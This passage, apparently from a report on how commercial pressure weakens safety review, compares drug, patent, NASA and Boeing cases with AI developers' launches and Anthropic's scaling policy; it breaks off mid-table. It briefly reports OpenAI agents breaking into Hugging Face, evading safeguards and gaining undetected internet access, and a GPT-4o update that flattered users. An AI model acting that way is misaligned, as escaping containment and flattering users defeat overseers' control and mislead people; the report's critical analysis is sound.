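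Cohen and colleagues tested whether the December drugs differed from the start. They were no more novel than other drugs, and the American result remained after adjusting for how widely patients used them. Companies might also have timed weak applications to reach a busy reviewer, so the researchers calculated when each decision was due for American drugs with known application dates. Drugs due in December were no more dangerous than others, which suggests that the problem was linked to the month when reviewers actually decided. Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure, though, because doctors and patients report them inconsistently.

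These reviewers had no sales bonus and no share in the drugs' profits. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the reviewers erred towards approval because approved drugs are easier to count than prevented injuries. They also note that if regulators are normally too cautious, faster approvals might benefit patients overall. An AI developer's reviewers could err towards approval in a similar way at the end of the year, even if it paid them no bonuses.

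### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner in the United States spends an average of 19 hours on an application and must presume that it meets the legal requirements. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is therefore expected to grant the patent. Each promotion cuts the time allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, and the most senior examiners have about half as long as the most junior.

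Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study the effect of review time. Their data covered 1.4 million applications (IPWatchdog, *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*, 2019). Examiners at GS-14, one of the highest grades, had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than examiners at GS-7. That comparison alone doesn't show that review time caused the difference, because the Patent Office may keep and promote people who were always more generous.

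Frakes and Wasserman therefore followed the same examiners through their careers. After promotions that cut their time allowance, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Comparing examiners with themselves removes fixed differences between people. It also helps distinguish the effect of less time from the possibility that examiners become more generous with experience, because experience builds up gradually while the time allowance drops at a promotion. But a promotion can also change an examiner's pay and supervision, which may account for some of the effect.

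IPWatchdog also reports Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling examination time would cut the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That is a large extrapolation, since no examiner's time was doubled in the study.

The Patent Office also has a financial reason to approve applications. In testimony to the Senate, Wasserman explained that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination. The office makes up much of the difference with fees that it collects only after granting a patent. This incentive could raise the grant rate across the whole office, but it would not explain why an individual examiner grants more patents after being promoted. Time pressure and the need for revenue can each distort the same review, and a company that removed one would still have the other.

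### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the joint had flown. The forecast was much colder. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center sharply challenged the engineers. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager. They approved the launch.

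The presidential commission under William Rogers (1986) concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer, which is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive. The commission also criticised NASA's schedule, which called for 24 missions a year by 1990 when the agency had managed only nine in 1985. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call about the cold before Challenger's launch. Safety staff at Marshall worked under the managers whose projects they were supposed to check.

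The seals had a long history of damage. In 1985 Marshall had formally barred further launches until someone resolved the problem, then waived the rule for six flights in a row. NASA's top shuttle managers did not know about the rule or the waivers. Nobody on the call pointed out that seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of 20 at 66 degrees or above.

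NASA's managers and engineers also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, heard estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure that ranged from about 1 in 100 flights among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in catastrophic failure. A review that relied on the managers' figure would have approved almost any launch, however strict its written limit on risk.

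In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed these events to a series of engineering decisions rather than the misconduct she had expected to find. When engineers first saw seal damage in 1981, they investigated, judged that the joint still had a safety margin and recorded the risk as acceptable. They did the same after later flights, and each decision became the starting point for the next. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". It closely resembles Rasmussen's model of drift, but Vaughan traced it through the documents of one group of engineers.

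Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's rules, contrary to the popular story that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule. The waivers that looked like evasions to outsiders were an official procedure. On the night before the launch, managers demanded the quantitative proof that NASA normally required, and the engineers could not supply it. The engineers' charts showed that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees, which seemed to undermine their argument about cold. In Vaughan's view, the decision was a mistake that people made by conforming to their organisation's standards.

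Vaughan argued that production pressure mattered because budgets and schedules had already shaped what NASA's staff considered normal, so managers did not need to choose consciously between money and safety. Her account fits the years of gradual acceptance well but is less complete for the final evening, when Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers after an important customer had objected. The engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that the participants expected his side to prove the launch unsafe. As at the Patent Office, anyone who lacked the time or data to make a case against approval would lose the argument.

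### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and another crew of seven died. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing shortly after launch. NASA had photographs clear enough to check for foam loss on 79 missions, and foam had come off on 65 of them. The designers had meant to prevent foam loss entirely, but after so many safe landings, managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

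The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) linked this tolerance to a deadline. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a booster. NASA kept flying and postponed the due date for explaining the incident until after Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

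The board also found that the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its money and could not do its own detailed analyses. Safety staff could either endorse the programme's work or argue against people who almost always had more information. The board thought cost and schedule could influence safety decisions in such a system without anyone intending it. It recommended a technical authority, funded from NASA headquarters, that would control all waivers and have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

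NASA had promised reforms after Challenger, yet the Columbia board found many of the same weaknesses 17 years later. Most of the people had changed by then, which strengthens the case that the structure mattered. But the comparison covers only two accidents in one organisation. The board had also consulted Vaughan, and her ideas shaped its analysis, so its agreement with her is only partly independent support.

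### Boeing's employees as certifiers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's own staff had done much of the checking.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law allows it to delegate work to manufacturers. Boeing ran a unit for this purpose. Its members, called authorised representatives, checked designs and test results against the safety regulations and could approve many of them on the FAA's behalf. They owed the FAA an honest judgement, but Boeing chose them, paid them and managed their careers. This arrangement resembles internal safety review at an AI developer, although the representatives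 applied rules that Boeing had not written.

Boeing had strong reasons to want quick approval and few changes. It was competing with Airbus for sales of short-haul aircraft, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required pilots to train in a simulator. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a chapter on production pressure that includes a countdown clock as one example.

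The same chapter covers Boeing's survey of its authorised representatives in November 2016, when certification of the MAX was well under way. Of the respondents, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Fear of reporting would also keep the FAA from learning about such pressure. The survey recorded perceptions, however, and did not establish how many people had approved something they would otherwise have refused. Without a similar survey at another manufacturer, it is also hard to tell whether 39 per cent was unusual.

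According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the findings quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). In a separate survey, FAA employees said their managers cared more about helping the industry achieve its goals.

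If the committee is right about the overruled experts, this comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than anything in the NASA cases, because the company acted to change a regulator's decision. The report gives one party's account, since the committee's majority staff prepared it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The FAA also sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on members of the unit, according to Claims Journal (2020). Such letters open an inquiry and do not establish guilt.

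Boeing replied to the report that change was hard but that the company was dedicated to it. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported that the FAA welcomed the scrutiny but maintained that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". The FAA's defence has some force. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, manufacturers' employees do certification work across nearly the whole industry. Most of the aircraft they certify fly safely, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes.

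### The reviews that went well

Like the evidence for Rasmussen's model, accident inquiries begin with disasters. They leave out reviews that went well under the same pressure and cases where a reviewer resisted it and prevented an accident.

Suppose managers put schedule pressure on 900 of 1,000 projects, and 1 per cent of projects end in disaster with or without pressure. Investigators would find schedule pressure in about nine of the ten disasters. Pressure would look like a cause even though it had no effect. To measure an effect, they would also need the disaster rate among the 100 projects without pressure, where they could expect only one disaster.

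Hindsight adds to the problem. A shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and engineers raised concerns about many of them. Investigators knew after the accident which warning to look for, while managers had to pick it out beforehand from the others, including some where acting on the warning would have delayed flights for no benefit.

The drug and patent studies are less affected by this selection because they include approvals that caused no trouble. They can estimate how much more often rushed decisions go wrong, but reveal little about how people made those decisions. Inquiries can show who objected, who overruled them and what reason they gave. Similar weaknesses appear in both kinds of evidence, which makes it more likely that time pressure contributed to the disasters but does not prove that Challenger, Columbia or the MAX would have been safe with a later date.

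### Similarities and differences at AI developers

Some features of these cases also exist at AI developers, but others do not.

| Feature | Other industries | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay and budget | The shuttle programme funded its safety staff, and Boeing paid its certifiers | The developer pays its reviewers, and one executive may run both research and safety |
| Deadline | Congress set the FDA's limits; NASA and Boeing largely set their own dates | The developer sets the date and can move it, though competitors and customers add pressure |
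| Rules | Boeing's certifiers applied public regulations | Reviewers mostly apply a framework that the developer wrote and can change |
| Past cases | NASA had inspected seals from many similar flights | Each major model is new, and few launches are closely comparable |
| Response after approval | Airlines had to ground aircraft, and a drug must be withdrawn from pharmacies | The developer can quickly restrict a model on its own servers, but cannot recall one that users have downloaded |

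The closest parallel is financial dependence. AI developers also usually don't need approval from a regulator like the FDA before a launch, although the 737 MAX case shows that an outside regulator helps little if its managers give way to the company.

The burden of proof is harder to compare. Developers' frameworks generally require evidence that safeguards are adequate before a release, the opposite of the Patent Office's rule. NASA also required its contractors to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but once a launch was close, the burden shifted to the engineers to show that it was not. A written rule therefore does not guarantee who will bear the burden of proof shortly before a launch.

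The lack of past cases affects drift in two ways. Repeated successes reassured NASA's engineers, while a developer that releases a very different model has less reason to rely on its record. But the shuttle's damaged seals were physical warnings that anyone could inspect and measure. A model may give no comparable warning before its first serious failure, particularly if the danger depends on a rare user or an untested ability.

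A developer can restrict a model after release, and this safeguard can justify approving a launch on less evidence than approving an aircraft would require. But reviewers may also be tempted to postpone difficult questions until after the launch. Postponing them would be reasonable for a fault that appears gradually and does limited harm, but not for one that helps somebody make a weapon before the developer notices.

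## Documents and testimony about particular AI launches

The public knows about individual AI model launches from a civil trial, leaked messages, former employees and a few company accounts. No public inquiry with the powers of the Challenger commission has reported on one. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie and, unlike anonymous sources, can be cross-examined, but one side in the lawsuit chooses each of them. Internal documents predate the dispute, but whoever leaks them decides which ones the public sees.

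### A test in India without approval

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which had to review powerful models before their first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft has said that the companies used this process for GPT-4.

Former OpenAI employees and journalists say that Microsoft broke the rule in 2022 by giving GPT-4 to Bing users in India before the board had cleared it. At first there was little evidence for this. In a 2023 statement to Semafor, Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some employees believed the tests had included GPT-4. He had heard from others that Microsoft lacked the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely,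 and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw replied that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's version of the story. He said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that this disputed episode was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the story.

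In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which contradicts Shaw's earlier denial and settles which model the company used. The evidence that approval was missing still comes from the magazine's sources and former employees. Shaw's mention of a predecessor fits poorly with Microsoft's own statement that the joint board's process dated from 2021.

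OpenAI's directors learned of the test in India by accident. According to a New Yorker article quoted in *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, an employee took one of the directors, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the deployment at the time, so it is unclear how much Altman could have told them.

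According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told the directors that winter that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI until late 2024, testified about the Indian test as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that the model itself posed little risk but the precedent mattered. Her concern fits the theory of drift, because when a company skips a required approval and nothing bad happens, its staff may conclude that the approval is optional.

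Microsoft had a commercial reason to move fast. Some of its employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. But that fear concerned the public release in 2023, and nobody has shown that the Indian test had a deadline. The case is a fairly well-supported example of a skipped review. It also suggests that a board shared by two companies has little power if one of them can start a test on its own.

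### A disputed exemption

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave the strongest evidence of an attempt to bypass the same board. In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati had the board review the model anyway.

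Murati's testimony is sworn, specific and first-hand. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, presents it as testimony that Altman lied. The testimony is good evidence that his statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it was wrong, because an executive can misunderstand legal advice. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

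Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she may have an interest in damaging Altman. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She probably would have left that out if she had simply wanted to harm him.

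Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed more broadly that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Press reports in 2025 had named GPT-4 Turbo as the model in Murati's story. If those reports are right, Molo's claim conflicts with her account that the board did review the model. Molo asked an expert witness, the former law school dean David Schizer, to assume that the claim was true. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer, who charged $1,500 an hour, answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion supports Campbell's point about precedent but does not show that a launch without review occurred.

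No published testimony establishes that Altman wanted to save time, although OpenAI had a public date to meet because it announced GPT-4 Turbo at a developer conference in November 2023. The case is best described as one executive preventing a review from being skipped. A junior manager would have found it much harder to insist on the review after hearing from the chief executive that the lawyers had approved an exemption.

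The court also heard from Shivon Zilis, a former director, who testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs support from another source. Toner had provided some in a 2024 interview, when she said the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

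### How the Musk trial ended

None of this testimony led to a ruling on safety review. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

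Musk had accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission and profiting from it. The cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors had to decide when the alleged harm to Musk occurred, and could do so without considering whether anyone had skipped a review of GPT-4. The verdict therefore does not establish whether the testimony about safety was true.

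OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk promised to appeal, but the judge suggested he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact (Fortune, 2026).

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July the Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three anonymous sources for the story, which the Sun Journal republished.

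A representative of the preparedness team confirmed the short schedule. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. His team had held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn’t cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She added that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

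The representative also said that in April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. This was sensible because a bad result would no longer cancel the event, which would reduce *D*, the reviewer's loss from a delay in the earlier example of an approval threshold. But the plan only helped with dangers that testers could find within a week. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

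None of the Post's sources claimed that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release, and the staff had expected it to pass. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated the model "medium" overall because of a borderline result on persuasion. That was the highest rating at which the framework then allowed a release. The case shows that the review was shortened, but not that a longer one would have changed the decision.

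Two resignations often cited alongside the GPT-4o launch are weaker evidence about it than they seem. Jan Leike, who led a different safety team, left days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but that remark did not mention the GPT-4o tests. William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had resigned in February and was describing earlier products.

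### Reviewers who objected

After ChatGPT became popular, Google hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two of the company's reviewers had recommended against the launch the month before because they believed Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their manager, Jen Gennai, then changed their document. The newspaper's sources said she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed additional risks. She said the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether the launch should go ahead, because Bard was an experiment.

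Google opened Bard to the public later that month and said that internal debate was why it released Bard as a limited experiment. The sources were anonymous, but Gennai confirmed on the record that she had edited the document, so the central fact is fairly secure. Either she overruled the reviewers, as her critics claim, or Google had already limited them to describing risks, without the option of recommending a refusal, as her account implies. In either case, the final document did not show that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

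OpenAI documented a similar decision itself. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In a post-mortem published in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, so they had no score to support their concern. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive reaction from users, and later described this as the wrong decision.

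This is the closest parallel at an AI developer to the American loan officers who ignored their own doubts about applicants with good credit scores. The users' ratings were easy to count, whereas the testers had only an impression. OpenAI's post-mortem is unusually strong evidence because the company was admitting a mistake, but it also chose what to include. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that users of the trial version had been more likely to return each day, a commercial measure. It also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had discussed the flattery before the launch, although according to the post-mortem, testers had not explicitly identified flattery as a problem. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI overruled a more precise warning than it acknowledged.

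OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches even when the measured results were good. This addresses the right weakness, because it gives testers' judgement some independent weight. The commitment would be more convincing if the company also published how often such judgements had delayed a release.

The most recent of these disputes concerns monitoring rather than test results. Some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to a New York Times investigation also published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*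 (2026). The employees said the company added no further security measures.

The executives gave the launch date as their reason, according to reporters who saw the messages, whereas in most of the other cases outsiders have to infer that a date influenced the decision. The exchange is therefore some of the best available evidence that a commercial target overrode a safety concern. However, The New York Times paraphrased the executives' replies, and only the employees, who spoke anonymously, say that nothing changed. It is also unclear whether the employees had any formal role in a review. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

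OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and did not dispute the emails in the remarks DT Next published with the story. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, an OpenAI executive told British MPs that the company was not "racing to the bottom" and cited its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release as evidence.

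It is uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected, which suggests the employees had identified a real weakness. But safeguards the company introduced after the attack also failed to contain its latest model. As with the O-rings, hindsight makes the employees' warning easy to pick out, and nobody outside the company knows how many other warnings the executives acted on or how many proved unfounded.

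The same investigation describes outside security researchers who felt that OpenAI had dismissed them. One group, Hacktron, had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer first called it "pretty sad" that the group had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. The episode supports the employees' description of how OpenAI reacted to bad news, but it concerns ordinary software flaws, not the review of a model.

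### Rules and automated reviews at Meta

A product team does not need to overrule reviewers if the rules already permit what it wants. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It listed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children as acceptable. Meta's chief ethicist and staff from its legal, public policy and engineering departments had approved the rules.

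Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesperson Andy Stone said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved the passages. They may have done so because each department checked only its own concern, with lawyers looking for legal risks and engineers for workable instructions, and nobody judged the whole. This is a guess, since Reuters did not establish how the departments divided the work.

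The evidence for a commercial motive is weaker than the evidence for the rules themselves. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions made them boring. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. The state says they show that safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for minors in early 2024 and that Zuckerberg preferred looser limits. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to create a misleading picture. If the state's reading is correct, Meta overruled its reviewers and then wrote easier criteria that made later objections unnecessary.

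For years, human assessors at Meta examined new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy and to users before launch. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements, and then confirm that it had met them. Human review would remain available but would no longer be the default.

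Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta told NPR that it was auditing automated decisions on projects that no human had assessed.

Under the plan, as in Gujarat's old audit system, the party under review supplies the facts. A team eager to launch can describe its feature as a minor change, and a program that has only the questionnaire cannot check whether that is true. Automation could still improve on Meta's previous process if it applied the rules more consistently and freed human reviewers for difficult cases. Much depends on the audits, and Meta has not published what share of the automated decisions it checks.

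In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and said that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work, so it carried out at least part of the plan. The cuts don't show whether more harmful features now get through, and NPR's documents described a process rather than a particular launch that went wrong.

### Safety staff at xAI

The evidence about xAI, Musk's AI company, is the weakest. In February 2026 a former employee told the Verge that safety was a "dead" part of the organisation and that Musk wanted the company's chatbot, Grok, to be more "unhinged". The Washington Post reported the same month that xAI had employed only two or three people on AI safety for most of 2025, while Musk pressed staff to increase the time people spent using Grok. Shortly before these reports, users had created large numbers of sexualised images of real people with Grok.

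Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and that a separate department would only reassure outsiders. That can work where every engineer has the time and authority to stop a launch, but it has the same risk as a review divided among teams. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. The reports describe a small team and a dismissive attitude, but not what any reviewer concluded about a specific version of Grok, so they cannot establish that xAI overruled or skipped a review.

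### Comparing the evidence

| Case | Best evidence | Commercial target | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft's confirmation of the model; former employees on the missing approval | Early use in Bing, with no known deadline | Skipped review |
| Murati and the disputed exemption, 2023 | Sworn, first-hand testimony | None shown | Attempted skip, which Murati prevented |
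| Google's Bard, 2023 | Anonymous sources; the manager confirmed her edits | Catching up with ChatGPT | Overruled reviewers |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Anonymous staff; the company confirmed the schedule | Launch date in May | Shortened review |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's own post-mortem | Users' ratings and, reportedly, daily use | Overruled testers |
| Meta's automated reviews, 2025 | Internal documents seen by NPR | Faster launches | Shortened review |
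| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Internal document that Meta confirmed | More engaging chatbots | Easier criteria |
| xAI's safety staff, 2026 | Anonymous former employees | Time spent using Grok | Not established |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Emails seen by reporters; anonymous employees | Release dates | Overruled employees |

The table cannot show how often commercial targets distort a review, because journalists write about disputes, lawyers call witnesses who help their client, and former employees who were satisfied with a launch have little reason to contact a newspaper. Developers release many models and updates each year, and reviewers may have worked without interference on most of them.

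OpenAI's prominence in the table is also a poor guide to how it compares with its competitors. A lawsuit forced its executives to testify, but no similar trial has examined safety review at Anthropic or Google. Kokotajlo, who now leads a research nonprofit and has often criticised OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2026 that OpenAI's security was especially bad but that other AI companies were not much better.

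Some disputes never become public. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the news site Vox reported on the requirement, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Colleagues with similar concerns and more to lose may well have signed and kept quiet.

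Every known dispute in the table also required somebody to object. If reviewers have come to share the product team's view, as Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts, they approve the launch without an argument, leaving no angry email to leak or resignation to report. The most thoroughly captured reviews are therefore the least likely to appear in this kind of evidence.

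## Changes to safety rules, testing budgets and teams

Anyone with an old copy of a company's safety rules can compare it with the current version to see what changed, even if captured reviewers left no written objections. Changes to testing budgets and teams are harder to track because developers publish little about them, so most of the evidence comes from the press.

The timing of a change alone does not show that a nearby launch or funding round caused it. If a developer has one such event a month, every day of the year falls within about two weeks of one, so even a rule change made on a random date would seem to have a commercial cause.

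### Anthropic's pledge to pause

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

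Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can contain the risk as well as they do.

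Anthropic does not promise to delay if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, although it "would strongly consider" pausing. It can also end a delay because a competitor has made progress, even if its own model has become no safer.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to meet the strictest safeguards, and the research organisation RAND describes the highest security level it defines as "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

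The old pledge may also have distorted the review. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. In the earlier approval example, a strict rule of this kind raises *D*, the reviewer's loss from a delay. Anthropic's reviewers can now report a high risk without stopping the company's work, which makes an honest report easier to write but also reduces its effect.

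The pledge had meanwhile become more expensive to keep. Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to figures in ETV Bharat. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, but the rewrite removed both the threshold and the obligation.

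Anthropic must have begun a rewrite of this size well before 10 February, and on that day it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues. Both facts weigh against the conclusion a critic could draw, that Anthropic moved the limit just before a model reached it.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, note that the pledge had never been unconditional. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 the exception became the rule. The standard therefore loosened in steps, as in drift, although Anthropic announced the last step and argued for it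 openly.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, they doubted it would ever have paused, and they preferred honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because it would no longer risk its reputation by breaking a public pledge. They would also have liked it to commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals.

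### What Anthropic loosened and tightened

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, published every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these. But if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. A second approval is useful here because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument especially attractive.

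Anthropic's changelog gives its reasons for most of the smaller revisions.

| Revision | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
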